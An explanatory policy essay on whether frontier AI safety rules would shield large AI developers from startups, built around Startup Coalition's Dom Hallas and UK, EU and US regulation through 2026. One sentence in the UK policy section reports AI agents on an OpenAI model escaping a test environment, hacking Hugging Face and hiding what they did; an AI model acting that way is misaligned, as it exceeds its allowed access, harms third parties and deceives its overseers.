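# Dom Hallas on whether AI safety rules protect large AI companies from startups

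## Dom Hallas, Startup Coalition and the British debate on AI rules

Dom Hallas is the executive director of Startup Coalition, a group that lobbies the British government on behalf of technology startups. Since 2023, governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States have debated safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some have passed them. One common objection is that such rules would help those companies, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford lawyers, auditors and long waits for official permission that a startup competing with them could not. Supporters of safety rules answer that lawmakers can write them to apply only to the largest developers. Hallas's job makes it easy to associate him with the objection, but his recorded statements on AI rules are narrower.

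### Hallas and his organisation

Hallas has run the group since January 2018, when it was called Coadec, short for the Coalition for a Digital Economy. He was previously a civil servant in the Department for Exiting the European Union, the ministry that handled Brexit. When he was appointed, Crowdfund Insider reported that he had earlier handled government liaison and communications for the India Smart Cities Challenge, an urban funding programme run by Bloomberg Philanthropies, and had been an account manager at Sovereign Strategy, a public policy consultancy, with clients interested in technology policy and financial regulation.

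According to his speaker biography for London Tech Week, Hallas also sits on the government's Digital Economy Council and its Tech & Telecoms Trade Advisory Group, and on the board of Allied for Startups, a global association of startup groups. UKTN's *Autumn Statement wish list and why UK tech thrives* (2023), the write-up of a podcast interview, lists him as a member of the advisory council of Seedcamp, an early-stage investor. UKTN also describes him as a key figure in the lobbying that preceded HSBC's last-minute purchase of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in 2023, which Startup Coalition counts among its successes.

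Startup Coalition predates Hallas's tenure. According to Ali and Nuthi in *一个支持创新的RIO*, Mike Butcher of the news site TechCrunch and Jeff Lynn of the investment platform Seedrs founded the group in 2010. The paper is a Startup Coalition publication that a Chinese research site reposted under a translated title, and it puts the network at over 4,000 startups, scale-ups and investors. FounderHub's *Get to know*, a profile on a website for entrepreneurs, has "over 4000 startups", while Startup Coalition told Parliament, in evidence on a data bill, that its community was over 4,000 "startups and investors". So the group speaks for people who fund young companies as well as those who run them. The FounderHub profile does not make clear what joining the network involves, or whether companies in it have any say over the group's positions.

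The staff cover AI along with visas, tax, open banking, cryptocurrency and energy. Kir Nuthi, the head of tech regulation, handles AI policy alongside copyright, cybersecurity and quantum computing. She previously worked on the EU's AI Act and for two American technology policy groups, NetChoice and the Center for Data Innovation.

Startup Coalition's funding is harder to establish. It matters because a startup lobby that took money from Google or OpenAI would be in an odd position to complain that safety rules protect them. The FounderHub profile describes the staff at length but names no funders. HSBC Innovation Banking and the communications firm Milltown Partners backed an afternoon event at which Startup Coalition marked a year of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, but sponsoring an event is very different from paying salaries. The board's membership is only indirect evidence.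 FF News reported seven additions under Hallas, while Britain still had members of the European Parliament. They included people from Bloomberg, the payments company Transferwise and the Oxford Internet Institute, but nobody from a large AI developer. It is unclear whether any large technology company contributes to the budget, and neither answer should carry weight in judging what Hallas says.

### Capture and entrenchment

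Critics of AI rules often use the phrase "regulatory capture" for two different complaints. The first is capture itself, in which a regulated industry steers rules or regulators to serve its own interests over the public's. The second is entrenchment, in which a rule makes incumbents (established firms, which in this debate are mainly the large AI developers) harder to challenge, whether or not anyone intended it. Evidence of capture has to come from lobbying records, drafts, meetings and appointments, because they show how a rule came about. Entrenchment is an effect of the rule, so the evidence for it is in costs, prices and the number of new competitors.

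A rule can protect established companies from competition even if they opposed it. Suppose Parliament required every AI developer to commission a £1 million safety audit, over the objections of every company in the industry. The audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with £1 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with £5 million. Economists call this a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that does not shrink with the size of the firm. It would give the larger developer an advantage without any regulatory capture.

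British copyright law may already work somewhat like this. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in autumn 2026 that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it, but rights over very large datasets are difficult and expensive to get. This is least of an obstacle for a company that can afford the rights or train its models in another country. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the British courts, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Copyright law could be a bigger barrier for a small British developer than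 for a large American one, even though AI companies did not design it for their own benefit.

Capture can also happen without any rule. An industry that persuades ministers to keep its obligations voluntary has steered policy to suit itself as much as one that helps draft a licensing law. Startups lobby too. Startup Coalition exists to influence policy, Hallas sits on two government advisory bodies, and his predecessor, Romilly Dennys, left Coadec to advise the cabinet minister responsible for digital policy. This is ordinary lobbying and doesn't show that startups have captured anyone, just as a meeting between a minister and the head of OpenAI doesn't show capture.

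### What the rules would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), a cross-party group of MPs, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China. The incumbents in the British debate are therefore largely foreign. Presumably, far more British startups build products on those models than want to train rival ones. A rule that is too expensive for newcomers to follow hurts the would-be rivals, while the startups building products suffer if a rule leads OpenAI to delay or withhold a model in Britain.

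AI licensing would require a developer to get official permission before building or releasing certain models. It is among the strictest possible safety rules because the developer has to wait for a decision before acting. It is separate from copyright licensing, in which a rightsholder gives permission to use a work, for example to train a model.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate its computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

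### British policy from 2023 to 2026

Britain initially chose not to write a new law for AI. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, that set out five general principles for AI and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The financial regulator, for example, would deal with AI in finance. The plan included no dedicated AI regulator and no licensing of models.

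Within months the government had turned its attention to frontier models. In November 2023 it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Hallas judged a success despite complaints that the organisers had left startups out. It also founded the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models before and after release. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on both, according to his official biography, and he now directs the institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has technical expertise but no power to compel anyone, so it depends on developers to give it access to their models.

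Labour promised to go further, proposing in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, it made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. More than two years later, the government had introduced no legislation on the subject, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give it a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but as of October it had not used that power.

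The King's Speech of May 2026 did little to change this. In *The King's Speech*, a newsletter for founders, Hallas counted 37 bills and draft bills and picked out those that mattered most to startups. None of those he picked dealt with frontier AI. The closest was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let startups test AI and other new technologies in supervised pilot schemes.

Pressure for a law grew over the summer, after AI agents acted in ways their developers did not intend. Rough describes one case in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for a new AI law and a single AI regulator. Its chair, the MP Alex Sobel, added that regulation should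 be proportionate and focus on the areas of greatest risk.

In November the business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including that the government has no statutory right of access to models, developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee also wanted developers to produce evidence of safety before release. Together, a duty to show that a model is safe and a power to stop its release would come close to licensing. They would therefore be open to the objection about startups, depending on which developers they covered.

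### Where things stood in December 2026

Labour still governs, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, with Jonathan Reynolds as business secretary and Narayan as AI minister. John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor in July, which some in the startup world disliked. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s startup adviser quits ahead of Budget over 'sideshow' treatment of entrepreneurs*, reported that Alex Depledge, the Treasury's adviser on entrepreneurship, was leaving and had complained of having to win the same arguments again with Healey and Reynolds.

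The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Britain has no AI licensing regime and no compute threshold, so any claim about how such rules would affect British startups is a forecast and must rest on evidence from other countries or industries.

Ministers have sent mixed signals about whether this will change. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By 12 October he was promising, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to "legislate wherever necessary". He had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services such as hospitals and energy companies. Officials would look at using it to deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and AI systems that evade human oversight.

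This bill may matter more than its title suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in late October that the government had tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It is unclear how important that clause is to ministers. At the end of November, when the bill had still not passed, the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), described it as covering essential services, data centres, IT providers and the reporting of cyberattacks within 24 hours, but did not mention any power over AI developers.

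Burnham's main effort is international. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Under it, independent experts would be able to check how developers manage risks, and developers would report incidents quickly. At home he is relying on cooperation. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described international agreement as coming first and dedicated British legislation afterwards.

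On 6 December Reynolds came out against a domestic law, saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing one (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought that a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release would be counter-productive, that no country could impose one alone, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Constantin also cited *Guardian* reporting that officials feared the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator.

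Reynolds worried that AI companies would leave Britain out. He did not make the startup objection that a law would shield them from competitors. His reasoning still shows how much leverage the large developers have over British policy, because the mere possibility that they might withhold their models counted against a law. That falls short of capture, which would require evidence that the companies had pressed for this outcome. The business committee drew the opposite conclusion from Britain's dependence on them. It believes voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, and its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

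## What Hallas has said about AI rules

Hallas does not appear to have taken a public position on whether Britain should pass a frontier AI law. His fullest statement on AI rules is *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos of trying to legislate away online harm*, an article he wrote for the newspaper City AM in autumn 2023, when the Online Safety Bill had passed Parliament but was not yet law. Most of the article is about that bill, which gives websites and apps legal duties to deal with illegal and harmful material. He feared it would become "the Dangerous Dogs Act for the internet", after a 1991 law known in Britain as well-meaning but badly drafted, and he wanted ministers to avoid the same mistakes with AI.

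Hallas advised deciding first what an AI law is for. "There is not one artificial intelligence", he wrote, and when a bill's subject is vague, people try to add their own favourite causes. People had wanted the online safety bill to ban everything from ticket touting to Photoshop. He also asked politicians to admit to trade-offs. On encryption, he thought, companies had denied that private messaging carries risks, campaigners had denied that encryption matters, and the government had denied that there was a trade-off. Finally, he complained that Britain gives enforcement bodies hard jobs without the money to do them. Almost half of crime was online, he wrote, but only a fraction of the policing budget went on tackling it.

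Hallas called the government's work on AI up to then "laudable and thoughtful", and none of this is an argument against regulating AI. A supporter of frontier AI rules could accept all of his advice. A law covering only the few companies that build the most powerful models might even pass his test of a clear scope more easily than the wide-ranging bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights now wants.

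Hallas came closest to the entrenchment argument when he wrote about the Age Appropriate Design Code, British rules on how online services treat children's data. He wrote that the code had led big technology companies to change their policies and had confused smaller ones, while enforcement was lacking everywhere. That is a complaint that unclear rules are harder on small companies. He did not claim that the big companies had gained business from the code or had wanted it. City AM lists four articles under his name, and the one containing this remark is the only one about AI rules.

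### His earlier argument about social media

In May 2018, four months into his job, Hallas argued directly that regulation can protect the largest technology companies, but he was talking about Facebook and Google. He was giving evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee for *The internet* (2018), an inquiry into whether to regulate online services. One idea was to make platforms legally liable for what their users post. Hallas replied that the largest companies could cope with this best, because they had the most resources and "armies of lawyers". He also said that encouraging Facebook to hire 20,000 moderators was no answer for the rest of the digital economy.

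The peers also asked him about tiered regulation, which puts heavier duties on large companies than on small ones. Many proposals for frontier AI rules work this way. He said that all startups want to grow, and that a tiered system would keep adding requirements as they did. He thought it was a mistake to take what Google and Facebook can do and scale it down for smaller companies, because compliance doesn't grow that way inside a business. The other witness, Antony Walker of techUK, warned against legislation that "entrenches incumbency". techUK is a trade association whose members range from the largest global companies to small British ones.

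Later that year, Startup Coalition, then called Coadec, and Allied for Startups surveyed investors. According to City AM's *UK investors warn tech giant regulation could harm startups*, 86% of the British investors who responded believed that policy designed to target global giants could inadvertently hurt startups. The newspaper did not report how many investors took part. The survey measured what investors expected from regulation, so it doesn't show whether startups actually suffered.

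Hallas was blunter in 2019, after the government published its Online Harms white paper, the plan that eventually became the Online Safety Act. Facebook was pointing out that it had hired 30,000 moderators. If everyone had to do that, he said in ITPro's *Government clampdown bolsters tech giants*, only Facebook and Google could survive, and "probably not even Twitter". He said this sort of regulation "entrenches the biggest platforms in the world" in practice. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had just called for new internet rules, which Hallas saw as "classic business protection" by a company that knew it was best placed to adapt. An unsigned Coadec article in City AM the same month, *Facebook and the tech giants are welcoming government regulation*, accused the giants of building a "regulatory moat" and said the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had already shifted the market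 in their favour.

With OpenAI in place of Facebook, Hallas's 2019 argument would be the familiar objection to AI licensing, including the suspicion of companies that ask for rules. There's no sign that he has publicly extended the argument to AI, and it doesn't automatically apply there. The white paper covered any site where users could post, which another critic told ITPro could include a local newspaper with a comments section. Small companies would have had the same duties as Facebook. A frontier AI law might apply to only a handful of developers, and the problem he described in 2019 would then arise only for a startup trying to join them.

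### The AI Startup Roadmap

In late October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Startup Coalition published *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* with two think tanks, Onward and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. They consulted more than 50 founders of AI startups and made 13 recommendations. In the institute's announcement, Hallas called the government's work on AI safety, and the summit in particular, "vital". He also wanted to draw attention to the other problems AI companies faced, so that Britain would have "not just" the safest AI ecosystem "but the best one too".

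A compliment in a press release is weak evidence of what Hallas thought, especially since he was a lobbyist whose members wanted things from the government that was about to host the summit. But the compliment fits the praise in his City AM article, and nothing he is on record as saying that autumn suggests he thought the safety work was a favour to large AI companies.

The founders were more worried about safety policy than Hallas sounded. They liked the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators, but feared that the growing focus on safety could "create an impetus for over-regulation", according to the Roadmap, which a Chinese research site reposted as Startup Coalition's *英国人工智能创业路线图* (2023). Some thought too much focus on safety would eventually make it harder for Britain to attract talent. They also worried about rules on how well companies must be able to explain a model's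 outputs. They believed more explainable models are often less accurate, and that strict rules could force companies to "dumb down" their products.

Simpson, in *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, set out four recommendations on regulation. The government should:

- expand the capacity of existing regulators as quickly as possible;
- work with them on guidance about how rules on liability, competition and copyright apply to AI;
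- pursue common rules with like-minded countries after the summit;
- speed up its plans for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

The first of these would cost public money and strengthen regulators, which fits Hallas's complaint about underfunded enforcement. The other nine recommendations were about investment, visas, university spinouts and computing power. None of the 13 mentions licensing AI models or setting a compute threshold.

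The founders feared that safety rules would hold back British AI companies in general, which is different from fearing that the rules would help OpenAI or Google at their expense. Regulation was only one of their four main concerns, and raising money came first. Because the three organisations chose whom to consult, the Roadmap is better evidence of what some founders worried about than of how common those worries were.

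### The EU's AI Act

A much more direct version of the entrenchment argument appeared in Brussels the same month. EU legislators were deciding whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI and foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. In *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* (2023), Allied for Startups opposed covering them. The group argued that such rules would create legal uncertainty, because a general-purpose system has no specific purpose by which to judge its risk. It said that requiring developers to publish a detailed summary of their training data was unworkable, and that the obligations "would essentially create entry barriers" to the market for general-purpose AI.

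For evidence, it cited a December 2022 survey in which 45% of startups considered their AI system general-purpose. That figure probably overstates how many would have faced serious obligations. The startups classified themselves before the EU had settled its definition, and a company that builds an app on someone else's model may well consider its product general-purpose. The final Act puts its duties for general-purpose models mainly on the companies that supply the models.

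EU negotiators agreed in December to include those duties. In *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), Allied for Startups welcomed the aim of a first AI law but complained that the deal had moved far from the European Commission's original approach. Hallas is on the group's board, but it is unclear whether he was in 2023, and the October statement has no signatories. These are the group's views, and his board membership is not enough to attribute them to him.

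Hallas's own recorded comment on the EU AI Act dates from June 2025, when dozens of European founders and investors asked the EU to pause its rollout. In Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), he said that in a global race the law's structure would "only serve as an anchor weighing down AI startups", and that it was in everyone's interests "to think again". This is his harshest recorded comment on an AI law. But he was talking about the whole Act, much of which covers particular uses of AI such as recruitment, and he didn't single out its rules for the most capable models.

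Hallas also didn't say who would benefit. Julia Elf, the co-founder of a health startup, did in the same article, and her argument could easily be mistaken for his. She expected the bigger companies to "probably be fine" because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff, and she predicted "more concentration" in the market.

### Where Startup Coalition favours regulation

Startup Coalition has supported regulation that imposes costs on companies. In 2025 it urged MPs to pass the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which lets the government require companies to share customers' data with other firms when the customers ask. The model was open banking, which does this for bank accounts. Startup Coalition credited open banking with over 12 million users and a £4 billion startup sector. It wanted to extend the approach to energy, property and other financial services because, it said, access to data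 "enables challengers to compete with incumbents". Its view of a regulation therefore seems to depend a good deal on which companies bear the costs and which benefit.

Startup Coalition has defended large AI companies' deals with startups. Its deputy executive director, Vinous Ali, wrote a paper on the subject in late 2025, which the Chinese site reposted under the translated title *推动未来*. Ali argued that few startups can afford the computing power, data and specialists needed to develop foundation models, and that partnerships with larger technology firms bring them money, computing power and customers. She criticised the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, for "a rapid, undifferentiated response to AI", which she attributed to its fear of acting too late, as many thought it had in earlier digital markets. She said firms were choosing different deal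 structures to reduce the regulatory risk.

In 2018 Hallas told the Lords that competition law was broadly effective but slower than ideal. By 2025 his organisation was complaining that the regulator had become too hasty. The two views are compatible, since a regulator that is slow to act in old markets can still be clumsy in new ones. Many of the startups Hallas represents need large technology companies as suppliers and investors, which gives them a reason to dislike rules that fall only on those companies. But a partnership can also leave a startup dependent on a company it might otherwise have challenged, which is presumably part of what concerned the CMA.

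### Copyright and licensing

Ali talked at length about copyright licensing when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025 (*AI and copyright*, 2025). She said the deals so far were mostly between large publishers and large model developers, for undisclosed sums, and that British AI startups had "absolutely no possibility" of joining in. She wanted to widen Britain's exemption for text and data mining, which lets researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission. The exemption covers only non-commercial work, so university researchers lose it when they start a company.

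Ali also opposed making developers disclose their training data in enough detail for individual creators to be paid. Models may train on billions of pieces of data, no register shows which are under copyright, and even storing the records would be expensive. She asked whether such a duty would "just lock out UK AI start-ups" that could not afford it. She began to explain that transparency also has other purposes, such as the AI Security Institute's testing of models before release, but the chair steered her back to paying creators.

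This is the entrenchment argument applied to AI, and it comes from Hallas's deputy. However, the rules in question concern copyright rather than safety, and the argument has weaknesses even there. The chair noted that a witness on the next panel was training on licensed data, so some companies can evidently do it. The exemption Ali wanted would also help large developers. Another witness, representing the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include many of the largest AI developers, also supported a text and data mining exception.

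So did Walker of techUK, who wrote *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI* with Ali for City AM in 2026. They said Britain's competitors already had more supportive copyright rules, and asked for a framework that would let technology companies "large and small" innovate. On copyright, then, the startup lobby and the large developers' lobbies want much the same thing.

### Sandboxes, growth and the frontier AI bill

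Startup Coalition published an AI Index in January 2026, which Hallas was due to present at the group's event on the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The index rated Britain the best place in Europe to build and expand an AI company, though far behind the United States. According to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026), the group complained of "regulatory sludge" and asked ministers to find and remove laws that held back growth. It also wanted them to prioritise the AI Growth Lab that year. The Lab is a government plan for sandboxes, which would loosen or suspend existing rules for participating companies. It has little bearing on what developers of frontier models should have to do.

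Hallas took the same line in his newsletter on the King's Speech in May. He wrote that Startup Coalition had "pushed for" the government's plan for pilot schemes, and he welcomed a new duty on many regulators to prioritise economic growth. He promised that the group would "always lean on the side of radical growth". He raised a concern about competition in digital identity, where he feared that a "government monopoly" would displace private companies, but he did not mention the large AI developers.

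Hallas does not seem to have discussed regulatory capture by AI companies, the licensing of AI models, compute thresholds or Labour's promised frontier AI bill in any interview, article, press quotation or parliamentary evidence from 2023 to 2026. He may well have opinions on all of them, and may have shared them in unpublished meetings. Judging by his comments on Facebook and on the AI Act, he might oppose a licensing regime, but that is a guess.

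Campaigns by Hallas's organisation, Startup Coalition, could still affect the frontier AI debate. In autumn 2026 Narayan claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without passing a law on it. Breese reported that Narayan's argument for not needing a bill rested on his claim about copyright law and on Britain's lack of the energy and data centres to build such a system. Startup Coalition has spent years asking the government for more computing capacity, and wants it to relax copyright law for AI training. If ministers agreed to both, much of Narayan's argument would no longer apply.

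## How safety rules could protect large AI companies

American investors and software developers, rather than Hallas, made this argument about AI most forcefully. In September 2023 Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had an audience in Los Angeles shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reported that Gurley quoted the economist George Stigler, who won a Nobel prize in 1982: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Gurley's example was Tropos Networks, a Benchmark-backed company that hoped to provide free wi-fi in city centres. He said that Verizon and Comcast responded by lobbying Pennsylvania's legislature for laws to protect their business, and that other states then passed similar laws. He thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was starting to do the same when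 he asked the Senate to regulate AI.

Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, had warned that June of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. Mollman pointed out that such investors might profit if the startups they own can challenge the leaders. That is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't make it wrong. The Tropos story shows that established companies sometimes use legislatures against a newcomer. Whether AI safety rules would have a similar effect depends on the mechanism, and some proposed mechanisms are more convincing than others.

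### Fixed compliance costs

Perault makes the argument about costs in *AI Model Facts*, which he wrote for Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Laws that require developers to publish information about their models usually carry penalties for mistakes, so a company has to pay people to gather and check the information. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers and a policy team that can persuade regulators to lighten the requirements, while a startup may have no in-house lawyer. Perault expects AI markets to become more concentrated in the long term, but he gives no figures for the costs or the concentration.

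Suppose a safety rule costs £500,000 a year to obey. That is 25% of revenue for a startup that earns £2 million, but 0.005% for a company that earns £10 billion. The large company would probably have more models to test and more reports to file, so suppose it pays 100 times as much, or £50 million. Even then it would spend only 0.5% of its revenue, and the startup's share would be 50 times larger.

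However, a startup with £2 million in revenue is probably not training a frontier model. A startup that is must have raised a lot of money, and if it spends £100 million on a training run, a £500,000 compliance bill adds 0.5%. Compliance costs would therefore be a minor obstacle to a well-funded company that wanted to compete with OpenAI. They matter most when a rule reaches ordinary startups, as the Age Appropriate Design Code did. Hallas thinks that code confused smaller companies.

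### Licensing

Licensing could be a bigger obstacle, because a company can't get past it with money alone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their developers. He called licensing "a potent centralization force". A newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing models, while the owners of those models would already be selling them. The licensing board would decide who could build what might become the most powerful technology in the world, so companies would have a strong incentive to try to capture the board.

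Waiting for a review also costs money. A startup that spends £1 million a month on staff and computing would use up £6 million in six months, while an incumbent could cover its costs with revenue from its existing products.

Howard's larger argument was about access to the models. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore push developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff could still study and modify the full model, and use it to build the next one faster. Outsiders would fall further behind with each generation, which would eventually reduce competition and innovation and raise prices. Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, especially in risky fields such as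 medicine, than how companies develop it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought market concentration could itself make AI less safe. If thousands of products run on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects all those built on it.

Howard also believed that governments could not enforce limits on training computation, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware over the internet. This is in some tension with his case, since a licence would not be much of a barrier if he were right. Both claims could hold if law-abiding startups applied for licences and everyone else ignored them, but then the main problem with licensing would be that it didn't work.

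It is also unclear how many companies a licence would keep out. Howard put the price of joining the leading developers at about $100 million in 2023, which already excluded most startups. The R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank worried about regulatory capture, cites research that found five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with about ten more close behind. A frontier licence would matter most to those ten. Few, if any, of the 4,000 startups and investors in Startup Coalition's network are likely to be among them.

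### Higher prices and narrower access

A rule could hurt startups that build products on other companies' models even if it doesn't apply to them, because their suppliers might pass on the cost of compliance or offer them less.

The effect on prices is probably small. In the example above, the large company could recover its £50 million by raising all its prices by 0.5%. A startup that spent £200,000 a year on the company's models would pay £1,000 more. Prices could rise much further if a rule drove rival suppliers out of the market, but there is no sign of that so far. According to the R Street Institute, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

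Losing access to the latest model would be more serious. A startup whose product depends on that model can't easily make up for a release that comes months late or goes only to approved customers. If a larger competitor is approved, the startup falls behind even though it has followed the rules and spent nothing on compliance.

### Open models

Startups can avoid depending on OpenAI or Google by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that sells access through its own service can block a dangerous user or fix a fault, but it cannot do either for copies that people have downloaded. If developers could be sued for any serious misuse by others, their lawyers might well advise them not to publish their models, and startups would have to go back to renting models from the incumbents.

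Gurley suspected that the incumbents wanted this, and thought they were criticising open-source AI "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Mollman quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed, though Sutskever believed that powerful models would one day make it easy to cause great harm. His remark is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI had a commercial interest in secrecy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sought a law against anyone else's open models. Altman had told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, though he added that they would still have to "comply with things".

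In 2026 a group of technology companies defended open models in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, partly on the grounds that such models encourage competition. Nvidia has a stake in this because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. A law that made developers liable for all misuse would endanger open models, but a law could require safety testing without imposing that liability.

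### Who writes the rules

Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. The R Street Institute argues that officials must therefore rely on the industry's expertise, and that companies can then shape the details of the rules, for example by defining legal categories so that the costs fall on others. Large companies already have lobbyists and relationships with lawmakers. Many of the entrepreneurs who would lose out have not founded their companies yet, so nobody represents them.

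The institute borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly benefited because the bans sent them customers. In the AI version, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists and established AI companies are the bootleggers. The theory doesn't require anyone to be lying, and some people in the industry may share the campaigners' concerns. It is hard to test because a law prompted by real danger and one prompted by self-interest might have the same supporters.

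Some of the dependence on industry is easy to see. Howard criticised a white paper and noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, recommends the leading developers' own safety frameworks as the starting point for official standards. In his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, he accepts that auditors might then only be checking companies against rules the companies wrote, but he argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones.

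The R Street Institute's remedy is private governance, in which industry bodies and insurers set the standards. It argues that competition among them would reduce the risk of capture. But large developers would presumably have a lot of influence over private standards too, and startups would have no elected lawmaker to complain to.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence that regulation can entrench large technology companies comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they also estimated that the law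 would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy. Because the law affected nearly every app in the store, there was no good comparison group, and some of the decline may have had other causes.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised concentration by 17%, and the companies that gained share included Google and Facebook. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

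Websites' fear of liability may explain this, rather than the suppliers' own compliance costs. A website could be liable for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, so a cautious website might have preferred a well-known supplier. Something similar could happen in AI if banks or hospitals decided that buying from a startup was a legal risk.

In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies in more than 60 countries by how exposed their industries were to the EU market. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, reduced exposed companies' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while the effect on large ones was not statistically significant.

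Together, the studies give some support to the 2019 claim by Hallas's organisation that the GDPR had shifted the market towards the giants. They are weaker evidence about rules for frontier AI, because the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, however small. Its effects are a better guide to those of a wide-ranging AI law than to those of a law covering a few developers.

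### American restrictions on releases in 2026

The United States came close to licensing frontier models in summer 2026, without passing a law. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary review process. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the process covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

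Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI complied but did not want such government control over access to be "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

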